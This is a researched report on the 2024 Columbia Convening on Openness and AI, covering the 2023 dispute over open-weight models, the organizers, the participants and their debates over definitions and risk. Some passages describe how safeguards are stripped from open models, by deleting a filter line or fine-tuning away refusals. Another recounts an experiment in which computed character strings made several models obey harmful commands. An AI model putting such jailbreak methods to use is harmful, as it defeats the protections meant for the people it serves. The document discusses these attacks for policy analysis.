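# Origins, Organizers and Participants of the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI

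## The 2023 dispute over open AI models and the joint statement

The Columbia Convening on Openness and AI was a one-day workshop on February 29, 2024. Mozilla, the nonprofit foundation and technology company behind the Firefox browser, hosted it with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics (IGP). According to Mozilla's *Technical Readout*, over 40 people from AI companies, nonprofit labs and civil society groups came to explore what "open" should mean for AI. The question had become pressing in autumn 2023, when researchers, companies and governments disagreed over whether developers should publish their most capable models.

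### What a developer releases

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. In 2023 the best-known examples included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model at $1.7 million to $3.4 million, and the cost of running it on a 750-word prompt at between 0.2 and 6 cents. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training and can run, study and change the model without asking the developer.

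An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, but it may not count as open source AI. Open source software has had a definition since 1998, with ten criteria for a license, including access to the source code, permission to make derived works, and no discrimination against particular groups or fields of use. Llama 2 does not meet this definition because Meta's license excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and bars people from training other language models on Llama 2's outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, accused Meta of misleading people by calling the model open source. A license that met the definition would not have ended the argument, because a model has parts that ordinary software lacks. A developer can publish the weights and withhold the training data, or publish the training code and withhold the weights, and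 experts disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as open source.

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, lay the options out as a scale:

| What outsiders get | Example in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) |
| Use through a website | Pi (Inflection) |
| Use through a programming interface | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
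| The same, plus further training through the interface | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights | Llama 2 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

The two sides of the 2023 argument were disagreeing about open-weight models, though they used different terms for them. Seger and colleagues call a model "open-source" if its architecture and weights are public, whatever the license, while Bommasani and colleagues use "open foundation models" for those in the bottom three rows of the table.

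### The case for holding weights back

Meta had already learned that developers keep little control over a model once they share its weights. In early 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers for noncommercial use only, and somebody leaked them within about a week. Two US senators then wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain about the release strategy, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

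Seger and colleagues, a group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the case for that worry in detail in September 2023. They first argued that nobody can recall weights once they are public. If the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep using it.

The safeguards are also easy to remove. A content filter is often extra code wrapped around the model, and users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its filter by deleting a single line. Refusals trained into the model itself take more work to remove, but a user can do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a chosen set of examples. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own interface can inspect those examples, but no outsider can when the user works on a private machine. Fine-tuning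 can also add a dangerous skill that the model lacked, though Seger and colleagues concede that this is harder because it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argued that developers should not open-source some of the next models, "at least not initially". They should instead share them by releasing them in stages, giving vetted researchers deeper access and letting outside auditors in. This conclusion was narrower than critics sometimes made it sound. The paper accepted that open source had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point of enabling the worst outcomes, such as a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.

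### The reply: compared with what?

The main reply developed at an online event on September 21, 2023, Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023), which research centers at Princeton and Stanford ran jointly. Organizers Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warned in *Is the future of AI open or closed?* that closed models could concentrate power to a degree unprecedented in the history of capitalism, and that open models might be easier to misuse. In *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, Klyman (2023) quotes Stanford professor Daniel Ho asking whether the marginal risk makes regulation necessary and whether open models need separate rules.

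Marginal risk is the additional risk from releasing a model, beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. For example, several studies of biological weapons risk had found that language models would produce alarming information about pathogens. Bommasani and colleagues answered in December 2023 that the same information was on Wikipedia, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory, equipment and considerable skill. They thought governments would do better to act at those later steps, for instance by screening customers who order genetic sequences.

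Two days before the convening, Kapoor and colleagues published a fuller version with six steps. The steps are to name the threat and the attacker, establish how much of the harm happens without open models, list the existing defenses, show what open models add to the harm, assess how easily society could defend against that addition, and state the assumptions. They graded seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six was by Seger and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues graded only its treatment of cyberattacks, which they faulted for not clearly naming the attackers and for not comparing open models with closed models or with information on the internet.

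This does not show that open models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show added risk by itself. The one study that passed all six steps found that most computer-generated child sexual abuse material came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues also found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low as of early 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defense.

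The two camps were largely answering different questions. Seger and colleagues asked what a developer should do about a model more capable than any yet built, while the marginal-risk papers examined the evidence about existing models. That evidence arrives after release, which is a problem if release cannot be reversed, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot handle risks nobody has thought of yet. But the argument that future models may be dangerous can always be made, whatever the evidence about current ones, and withholding a model has drawbacks too. Neither group had a way to weigh those drawbacks against the risk, and Kapoor and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not do so.

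### The joint statement

By late October the argument had moved from papers into politics. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, called for a report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. On November 1 the British government opened a two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Today in the Markets reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, were calling for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models. LeCun disagreed. In Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), dated October 31, he accuses the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

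Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out between the order and the summit, probably on October 30 or 31. The page has no date, but Mozilla and Columbia IGP both place it in October, and a Mozilla blog post of November 7 dates its authors' signing to "last week". IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, written in 2026, names three drafters: IGP's own Camille François, and Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir, both then at Mozilla. IGP is an interested party and was writing almost three years later, but the order of signatures fits its account fairly well, with François first, Surman second and Bdeir 44th.

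The text is short. The signatories concede that bad actors can abuse open models, and reply that the same holds for proprietary ones. They claim that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power and hurt competition. They call the belief that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They want investment in openness for three purposes:

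1. to speed up understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research;
2. to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
3. to lower the barriers for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly.

Seger and colleagues had not defended the "only way" claim in that sentence. They wanted outside auditors and research access, which were compatible with much of the first two aims. The real disagreement was about whether developers should publish the weights of a very capable model, and the joint statement does not address that question. It never uses the word "weights", defines "open", or gives a test for when a release would be unwise. The signatories explain why when they describe their perspectives as sometimes "divergent", including on how to manage and release open source AI. The statement was presumably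 kept vague so that so many of them could agree to sign it.

### Who signed

The statement had few signers at launch. Techpresso (2023), a newsletter, reported over 70 on November 2, and DistilINFO reported LeCun and 70 others. These counts may share a source, since similar coverage in Baseline credits TechCrunch. By Mozilla's own count, the statement had over 1,500 signatures by November 7 and now has 1,821, though the site shows only 82 names. IGP similarly reports "more than 1,800". On Mozilla's figures, more than four fifths of the signatures arrived in roughly the first week.

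Two signatories were serving ministers responsible for digital affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. Those from industry included LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI, and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm a16z. Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, also signed, and in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) he urged governments not to stifle open source development. But Amba Kak of AI Now and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who are better known as critics of big technology companies, signed too. So did Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Jimmy Wales of the Wikimedia Foundation. Stefano Maffulli signed as head of the Open Source Initiative, which had just accused Meta of misusing the term "open source".

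Several signatories had a commercial interest in keeping open-weight models legal. That interest is relevant to how "open" would be defined, though it does not make their position wrong. In December, Meta became a founding member of the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI. Fortune (2023) asked whether such efforts might mostly benefit incumbents and noted that the alliance had not yet settled on its own definition of "open".

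Nine of the 82 people on the list also co-wrote Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper, which has 25 authors. The nine include Pineau and Maffulli but neither of the two lead authors. This overlap does not invalidate the paper's framework, but it means the framework is not an outside assessment of the dispute. There was also some exchange between the two sides, as Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the fifth signatory, had given feedback on Seger and colleagues' paper.

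### Does scrutiny make models safer?

For software, the signatories' central claim has decent support. Bommasani and colleagues report that there is no empirical evidence that open source software is less secure than closed software, and the US Department of Defense credits outside review of source code with finding defects that the original developers miss. Outside access helps with models too. Seger and colleagues accept that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, needs full or nearly full access. Developers of open models also tell the public more, scoring on average 20 percentage points higher than closed developers on a 2023 transparency index. But weights alone are not enough for every kind of scrutiny. Researchers need the training data to find out where a model's biases come from, and many open-weight developers do not release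 it.

Both sides of the dispute cited the same 2023 experiment. Researchers used the weights of two open-weight models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a request, make a model obey harmful commands. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate, Surman (2023) cited the experiment in favor of openness because open models had let outsiders test closed ones. Seger and colleagues had already cited it against openness because publishing one model had exposed the weaknesses of others.

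Both readings are accurate, and which one to choose depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the researchers behind the experiment, told the September workshop that both open and closed foundation models have some "unpatchable bugs".

The comparison with software does not extend to repairs. A programmer can usually patch a hole in a program and send the patch to users through automatic updates, but a model's weights contain no faulty line to correct. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the paper that came out of the convening, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) point out that there is no simple way to remove one piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. They also ask whether a model's "source code" would be the dataset or the weights.

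Incentives to update also differ. A software update normally protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes a capability, so the users who most want that capability have a reason to keep the old copy. Peter Cihon of GitHub, the code-hosting company, argued at the workshop that the vast capabilities of foundation models also give their developers more responsibility than software authors have.

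So the software record is good evidence that openness helps people find problems, but much weaker evidence that the problems then get fixed. The joint statement does not distinguish finding problems from fixing them.

### "A Third Way on AI"

Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a blog post published on November 7, gives the fullest account of the letter's purpose. The blog names only Surman, then president of the Mozilla Foundation, as author. There was a second author, since the text refers to the letter "we both signed" and the blog's record of the post has two author entries.

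The two authors rejected a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear" and asked for well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. They were pleased with the executive order, particularly its instruction to the Department of Commerce to collect views on models with widely available weights. They were less pleased with the summit, where they heard too much about self-regulation and hints of a licensing scheme for large language models. They conceded that open source would not solve every problem and that companies could twist it to consolidate their power. Surman was firmer on this in his Senate submission, dated the next day, where he warned that not everything labeled "open" really is and urged binding rules that would also cover open source developers.

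Surman and his coauthor hoped the letter would be "part of something bigger". They saw a growing community of people willing to work on AI governance, even with people they usually disagreed with. They did not propose a meeting, but in 2026 IGP described the February 2024 convening as the same coalition coming to Columbia.

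## How Mozilla and Columbia organized the February 2024 meeting

The two hosts began work almost as soon as the joint statement was out. When they released the convening's paper on May 21, 2024, they had been working with outside experts "for the past six months", according to Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence*, which puts the start in about November 2023. François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) later wrote in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* that the "Columbia Convening series" started in October 2023 with the statement itself, a letter that Mozilla and Columbia coordinated.

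Mozilla and Columbia had a reason to meet early in the year, because in February 2024 the US Department of Commerce opened the public consultation on open-weight models that President Biden's executive order had required. Mozilla's official announcement, *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024), called for more people to respond. The hosts also wanted researchers, developers and policymakers to have a shared vocabulary, as Mozilla wrote two years later in *A New Framework for Open Source AI*. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI*, they were not trying to define open source AI. The Initiative was already drafting a definition, and leaving that work to it probably made it easier to invite people with incompatible definitions.

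### Mozilla

Mozilla's interest in openness goes back to the late 1990s, when Microsoft nearly had a monopoly in the browser market. Mozilla responded with an open source browser, Firefox. The Mozilla Foundation wholly owns the company that makes Firefox, and a Mozilla representative told OpenUK, a British open technology group, that this ownership helps keep the work in line with the organization's mission.

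In early 2024 Mozilla argued that AI was following the same path as browsers. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues complained that leading AI companies had stopped publishing papers and started selling access through programming interfaces. They described big technology companies' heavy investments in OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to control the field and strengthen the investors' cloud computing businesses. They proposed openness, competition and accountability as the remedy.

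The report updated a 2020 white paper, which had listed four ways to make AI more trustworthy: changing developers' norms, building better products, raising consumers' awareness and strengthening regulation. The earlier paper centered on people's control over their experience online and on holding companies accountable for harm. Surman and colleagues wrote that they had since "come to believe" that open source and broad market access were key to both goals. Mozilla's emphasis on open source in AI was therefore fairly new, though it had 25 years' experience with open source software.

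Mozilla had also invested in AI by then. In March 2023, *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* (Surman and Draief, 2023) announced Mozilla.ai, a startup that would build open source AI tools, beginning with a "trust layer" on top of large language models. Mozilla also had an investment fund, Mozilla Ventures, and a project called llamafile, which packages a language model as a single file that runs on an ordinary computer. People from all three attended the convening.

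Mozilla was therefore not a neutral host. Restrictions on open models would have hurt its own projects, and the announcement's question of how openness could "best enable trustworthy and beneficial AI" was based on the assumption that it could. But Surman and colleagues admitted that open source generative models were not yet easy to use or trust.

### The Institute of Global Politics

IGP was less than six months old at the time of the convening. Columbia University (2023) announced the institute on September 7, 2023, and it held its first summit on October 3. Its founders were Keren Yarhi-Milo, the dean of SIPA, and Hillary Clinton, the former US secretary of state, who had joined the faculty that January and chairs the institute's faculty advisory board. Columbia SIPA's *New Institute in Town* recounts that Yarhi-Milo pitched it to Clinton as a place to turn Columbia's research into "real-world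 policy solutions". Its five subject areas were technology and innovation, geopolitical stability, democracy, climate and development, and the economy. The first 14 visiting fellows included Maria Ressa, a journalist who later signed the joint statement, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

The institute's early AI work was mainly about democracy. In early October 2023 it announced a lab on AI and democracy led by Ressa and Camille François, in partnership with the Paris university Sciences Po. The lab was part of the États Généraux de l'Information, a national consultation on the information society launched by French President Emmanuel Macron. In the Institute of Global Politics' *SIPA's IGP to Participate in President Macron's Landmark Commission on Information* (2023), Ressa warned about disinformation in the many elections due in 2024. François wanted to "bridge the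 knowledge gap" between experts on democratic theory and AI developers. The lab planned to hold roundtables and set up partnerships between companies that build language models and scholars who study the models' dangers.

The February convening looks like a meeting of that type, though neither host has described it as the lab's work. It was probably also less important to the Institute of Global Politics (IGP) than to Mozilla. IGP's *Inaugural Year*, which reviews October 2023 to May 2024, includes a March summit on AI and elections among its selected events but omits the convening. This is weak evidence, because the selection favors large public events. The participant list is better evidence. Eleven of the 44 people on it have a Mozilla title, counting a Mozilla fellow and the staff of Mozilla's ventures, and one has a Columbia title.

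### François, Bdeir and Surman

François was the only person from Columbia. She had earned a master's degree at SIPA in 2013, taught there, and held a Mozilla fellowship, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Camille François*. The participant list gives her title as IGP faculty affiliate. According to IGP, she was one of the joint statement's three drafters. She and another drafter, Ayah Bdeir, then wrote the announcement of the convening. Basdevant and colleagues credit them both in a footnote, and the two are the paper's corresponding authors. Its first-named author is Adrien Basdevant, a technology lawyer, but François submitted the paper to a public repository on May 17, 2024.

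François had made her career in disinformation and online safety. She advised the French government's chief technology officer and was principal researcher at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds technology for security problems. She was also chief innovation officer at Graphika, a company that detects disinformation networks. For the US Senate's intelligence committee, she co-led one of two independent investigations of Russian interference in the 2016 election. An older biography, the Institute of Global Politics' *Camille François*, credits her with the Actor-Behavior-Content framework, which separates who is behind a disinformation campaign, how they operate and what they post. The framework influenced how large platforms moderate content. She later ran trust and safety at Niantic, an augmented reality game company.

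François was among the first to apply methods from cybersecurity to online harms, according to Columbia SIPA's *Camille François*. These methods include bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws, and she co-led a project on bounties for harmful algorithms at the Algorithmic Justice League. Bug bounties are based on the assumption that outsiders will find problems the developer has missed, and the signatories of the joint statement made the same assumption about open models.

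She is now an assistant professor of professional practice at SIPA, where she and Ressa lead IGP's Technology & Democracy Initiative. She is also president of ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open source safety tools.

Bdeir, then a senior advisor at Mozilla, seems to have done about as much for the convening as François did. Both names are on the announcement and on the paper's contact line. Bdeir was also the second-named author of Mozilla's trustworthy AI report, which explained why Mozilla cared about openness. Surman's contribution was probably more strategic. He chaired Mozilla.ai's board and was the report's first-named author. He also attended the convening and is one of the paper's 16 authors. Neither host has published a list of who did what, so this division of labor is inferred from bylines and job titles.

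### The background document and the diagrams

Before the meeting, a subgroup wrote a background document to give everyone a common starting point. The organizers have not published it in its original form or named its writers. They gave more detail about the backgrounder for their second convening, in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve people spent six weeks on that 40-page document.

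Much of the backgrounder probably survives in the paper, which the Open Source Initiative describes as based on it. The paper's survey of earlier attempts to describe openness likely comes from the backgrounder. Some of these attempts place a system on a scale from closed to open, some give it a score, and others sort systems into open and closed. The participants reviewed research of this kind at the meeting, but the writers kept working on the text afterwards, since the survey includes a framework that came out in March.

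The organizers also brought two draft diagrams of the AI stack (all the parts of an AI system). Mozilla included both in its technical readout and noted that it was revising them based on the discussion. The first diagram divided the stack into three dimensions: the things a developer makes (such as code, datasets and weights), the documentation, and the terms of distribution. It divided each dimension into smaller components that a developer could release or withhold.

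The second diagram showed levels of openness for each part, with a path connecting them, because some benefits depend on several choices at once. For example, a researcher might need the code, the data and the weights to reproduce another team's results.

The drafts changed after the meeting. Participants had asked for attributes beyond the model, including hardware, and the May paper added an infrastructure layer below the model and a layer above it for the product and its user interface. The March readout had listed guardrails, such as content filters, among the things a developer makes. The May paper made safeguards, like documentation and licensing, an attribute that can apply to any part of the system. The participants evidently helped shape the text, although the published versions do not show who proposed which change.

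### The day of the workshop

The announcement lists Alix Dunn of the consultancy Computer Says Maybe as "Facilitator", the only title given that describes a job at the meeting. Having an outsider run the discussion made sense because one host had a declared position on the subject, but the organizers have not described how Dunn ran it.

No agenda is public. The nearest substitute is a summary in *Policy Readout* by Tiwari (2024), who was Mozilla's head of global product policy. In Tiwari's account, the "day-long workshop" began with the benefits of openness, such as reproducible research and a wider range of developers, then covered the parts of the AI stack and the risks of opening each one, and ended with policy recommendations. This order may reflect the document's structure as much as the day's schedule.

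The venue is not public either, and the organizers' 2024 accounts do not name the city. The meeting was most likely in New York, since IGP later described the coalition as coming to Columbia. The event's name alone does not confirm this, because the second Columbia Convening took place in San Francisco.

The hosts have not said who paid for the February 2024 meeting. François and colleagues thank Mozilla and Columbia for "funding and hosting" the second convening. The two may well have funded the first as well, but there is no published budget or list of funders to confirm it.

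The announcement was published on March 6, 2024, according to the blog's own record of the post on Mozilla's site. The page itself gives the date as May 6, which must be wrong because both readouts, dated March 27, already link to the announcement.

### Named participants, unnamed speakers

Many policy meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Neither Mozilla nor IGP says in its published accounts that the rule applied to the convening. Strict use of the rule seems unlikely because Mozilla published a group photograph and the names and job titles of 44 people, though the participants may have agreed to that.

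The organizers followed half of the rule. They named the people who attended, but the readouts attribute opinions only to "participants", sometimes "some" or "many" of them. An attendee's blog post for the Open Source Initiative, *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available*, also attributes no opinions to other attendees. The writer is evidently Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's director, since the post has "myself" where the readouts have his name. He gives his own organization's view, that an AI system either meets the criteria for openness or does not.

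This arrangement has advantages for a group that included both Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes large technology companies. People can try out a compromise or concede a point without having it reported as their employer's policy. The hosts could still show policymakers how wide a range of organizations had taken part.

Outsiders cannot check how far the participants agreed. Tiwari reports a "consensus" on considering openness across the whole AI stack, and recommends legally required risk assessments for certain uses of AI. Yann LeCun had accused rival companies of seeking regulatory capture four months before the meeting. His name on the list shows that he attended, but not whether he supported those assessments, opposed them or discussed them at all.

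Readers also depend on one host, Mozilla, for the summary of the meeting. Its employees wrote both readouts, Nik Marda the technical one and Tiwari the one on policy. Six other participants reviewed one or both drafts. Five of them worked outside Mozilla, which makes the review a reasonable check against plain misreporting, but it is a weaker check on emphasis because most participants were not reviewers. To learn what a particular participant thought, readers need to consult what that person published elsewhere.

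## Who attended and what they disagreed about

The table below sorts the 44 people on Mozilla's attendance list by their affiliation in February 2024. A dagger marks the 19 who are also among the 82 signatories Mozilla displays under the joint statement.

| Type of institution | Attendees | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's own organizations | Mitchell Baker†, Mark Surman† (Mozilla Foundation); Ayah Bdeir†, Nik Marda, Udbhav Tiwari, Imo Udom† (Mozilla); Stefan French, Victor Storchan† (Mozilla.ai); Mohamed Nanabhay† (Mozilla Ventures); Justine Tunney (llamafile); Deb Raji† (Mozilla fellow, also UC Berkeley) | 11 |
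| Companies | Anthony Annunziata (IBM); Philippe Beaudoin† (Waverly); John Borthwick† (Betaworks); Peter Cihon (GitHub); Michelle Fang (Cerebras Systems); Yacine Jernite†, Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face); Yann LeCun† (Meta) | 8 |
| Nonprofit and public labs | Stella Biderman†, Aviya Skowron† (EleutherAI); Merouane Debbah† (Technology Innovation Institute); Nathan Lambert (Allen Institute for AI); Deval Pandya (Vector Institute) | 5 |
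| Universities | Camille François† (Columbia); Kasia Chmielinski, Kevin Klyman (Stanford); Sayash Kapoor (Princeton) | 4 |
| Open source bodies | Brian Behlendorf† (Linux Foundation); Stefano Maffulli† (Open Source Initiative) | 2 |
| Civil society and journalism | Kevin Bankston (Center for Democracy and Technology); Zoë Brammer (Institute for Security and Technology); Amba Kak†, Sarah Myers West (AI Now Institute); Ryan Merkley (Conscience); Madhulika Srikumar (Partnership on AI); Nabiha Syed† (The Markup) | 7 |
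| Funders | Govind Shivkumar (Omidyar Network); Martin Tisné (AI Collaborative, The Omidyar Group) | 2 |
| Consultancies and law | Adrien Basdevant (Entropy Law); Glenn Brown (GOB Advisory); Julia Rhodes Davis, Alix Dunn (Computer Says Maybe); Helen King-Turvey (Philanthropy Matters) | 5 |

A few of these placements are debatable. Raji could count as a university researcher, and counting Basdevant, who has a Mozilla affiliation on the May paper, would raise Mozilla's total to 12. Either way, about a quarter of the attendees had a tie to the host. Of the 33 people listed without such a tie, 12 are among the displayed signatories. The overlap may be larger, since the site displays few of the signatories.

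Nobody on the attendance list came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and nobody is listed with the title of a serving government official, although two ministers had signed the joint statement. The list also includes nobody from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers had led the case for withholding some weights, or from the French developer Mistral AI, although three people from Mistral are among the statement's displayed signatories. Mozilla has not published a list of invitations, so we can't tell who declined and who was never invited.

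The attendees set out their differences in their own publications, some of which came out after the meeting.

### A scale or a threshold

Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A year before the convening, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access to an AI system, on which Bommasani and colleagues later built their own scale:

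1. **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use it, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
2. **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as OpenAI did with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.
3. **Hosted:** people use it on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. **Cloud-based or API:** people send it requests through a programming interface and can sometimes fine-tune it, as with GPT-3.
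5. **Downloadable:** people can download the model, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open:** every part is available, as with EleutherAI's GPT-J.

Solaiman does not treat the last level as the goal. More access makes outside audits and research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Less access concentrates power in the few companies that can build such systems. People who can download a large model may still be unable to use it, because it may not run on an ordinary computer. *Beyond Release* (2025) examines this gap between what a developer makes available and what people can actually access.

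Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, opposed treating "open source" as a matter of degree. "Open Source is a binary concept," he wrote in the Initiative's forum, in the 2024 thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. In his view, users either get full control over the technology or they do not, and a system that almost qualifies is still not open source. He was mainly worried about companies that use the label too loosely. He compared them to Microsoft, which shared some of its code under restrictive terms in the early 2000s, and pointed out that the label has great market value. It also has legal value now that the EU's AI Act exempts open source AI from some obligations.

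Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights under a standard open source license but does not disclose the training data. On Solaiman's scale, the model would be "downloadable", one step below the top. Maffulli would say it is not open source, whatever its license. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which its board approved in October 2024, even "Open Source weights" must come with the training code and detailed information about the data. The April 2024 draft already required the information about the data.

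These two answers are compatible. Basdevant and colleagues list as a point of agreement that open weights do not necessarily mean open source. BLOOM, a model built by the volunteer coalition BigScience, is a harder case. Solaiman classes it as fully open because BigScience released all of its parts. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, BLOOM would probably pass only if BigScience changed the legal terms, which restrict how people may use the weights. So Solaiman's scale is about what people can obtain, while Maffulli's test also covers what they are allowed to do with it.

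People who wanted a strict yes-or-no definition disagreed about what it should require. Several writers in the forum thread wanted developers to release the training data. Maffulli replied that nobody retrains a model from scratch just to check that it can be done. He also cited EleutherAI's Pythia, one of the best-documented models. Its training dataset, the Pile, had been public until a copyright complaint led its hosts to take it down. If open source status required the data to be available, Pythia might have lost that status without its developer changing anything.

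The definition instead requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Nathan Lambert, whose institute makes the OLMo models, explained this compromise in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, writing that a workable definition cannot require developers to do something potentially illegal with data. Applying the definition still takes judgment. In the forum, Maffulli listed Falcon, from Debbah's Technology Innovation Institute, among the models that failed for not sharing data information, but the Initiative's later guide says Falcon would probably pass if its legal terms were different.

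In the same thread, a language scientist who helps run an index of model openness defended measuring openness by degree. If one developer publishes only its weights and another publishes its data and code but restricts some uses, both fail Maffulli's test, though the second is far more useful to a researcher. Measuring each part separately also shows what a company has held back. But the scientist conceded that lawmakers probably need a clear definition, and this seems right, since a regulator has to decide whether an exemption applies. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Maffulli again describes open source as a threshold that different kinds of license can meet.

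### Licenses and acceptable use

Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that trains and releases language models. Basdevant and colleagues cite a December 2023 post of hers in favor of standard open source licenses, which make it easier to combine code from different projects and protect both owners and users from frivolous legal claims. She thought custom licenses hurt the field. In a July 2023 post, EleutherAI had praised Llama 2's license as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company of spreading "misinformation" about it. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reproduces that post.

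Many custom licenses list forbidden uses. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman argued that developers cannot decide in advance which uses are acceptable because that depends on circumstances they do not know. She said they should instead publish what they know about a model's limits and biases so that whoever deploys it can judge. She was not discussing licenses directly, but her argument gives a reason to doubt such lists. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* makes a similar point about Llama 2, whose policy bars uses that might benefit society, such as some involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances. This argument works well for users who mean no harm but does not help with those who do, although they are unlikely to obey a license either.

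Biderman is partly on both sides of the argument over whether openness comes in degrees. She welcomed the Initiative's definition when it came out, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. But Basdevant and colleagues place her among those who measure openness by degree, because she had published charts rating the openness of a model's code, data and weights separately.

Standard licenses are now more common than custom ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licenses, while 17.8% have custom licenses with use policies, not counting Google's Gemma models. But these licenses do not require developers to disclose training data. Biderman told the Senate that every month she heard from another organization that wanted to be more open but was held back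 by legal uncertainty. She asked above all for clarity on copyright. Developers that keep their data secret may therefore be doing so for fear of a lawsuit, and a stricter definition of open source would not remove that fear.

### How risk grows with access

Zoë Brammer had written the most detailed study of risk by anyone on the list apart from Kapoor's work. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, set out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and assessed six types of risk at each level. Four of these increased with access:

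- malicious use, such as fraud or attacks on infrastructure;
- failure to comply with rules;
- taking humans out of decisions;
- capabilities that the developer had not foreseen.

The risk of a race in which labs cut corners increased at the highest levels, assuming the winner takes all. The risk of reinforcing social bias went up and down.

Brammer based these findings on interviews, a survey and a working group that met in private. Where evidence was missing, Brammer relied on the group's judgment, and acknowledges this. The study's named contributors include Lambert and Elizabeth Seger, lead author on the best-known paper in favor of withholding some models' weights. The study focused on risks because Brammer considered the benefits of access better understood. It therefore cannot be used to determine whether a particular release would do more harm than good.

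Brammer's findings show whether a risk rises or falls as access increases, but not how large the marginal risk is, which was the question for Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton. Kapoor also doubted that a model could be safe or unsafe by itself. In March 2024 he and Arvind Narayanan wrote, in a passage that Basdevant and colleagues quote, that safety "depends to a large extent on the context and the environment". For example, a model asked to draft a bank's email to a customer cannot detect whether the request comes from the bank or from a fraudster.

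The practical disagreement is about where to put the controls. If risk depends mostly on access, the time to act is when the developer decides whether to release the weights. If it depends mostly on use, banks, email providers and online platforms can do more. Kapoor's argument is strong for fraud, where other people can still stop the attack after the model has been used. It would be weaker for a harm that nobody could block later, and Brammer's study is more useful there because it treats different kinds of risk separately.

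### Who gains from openness

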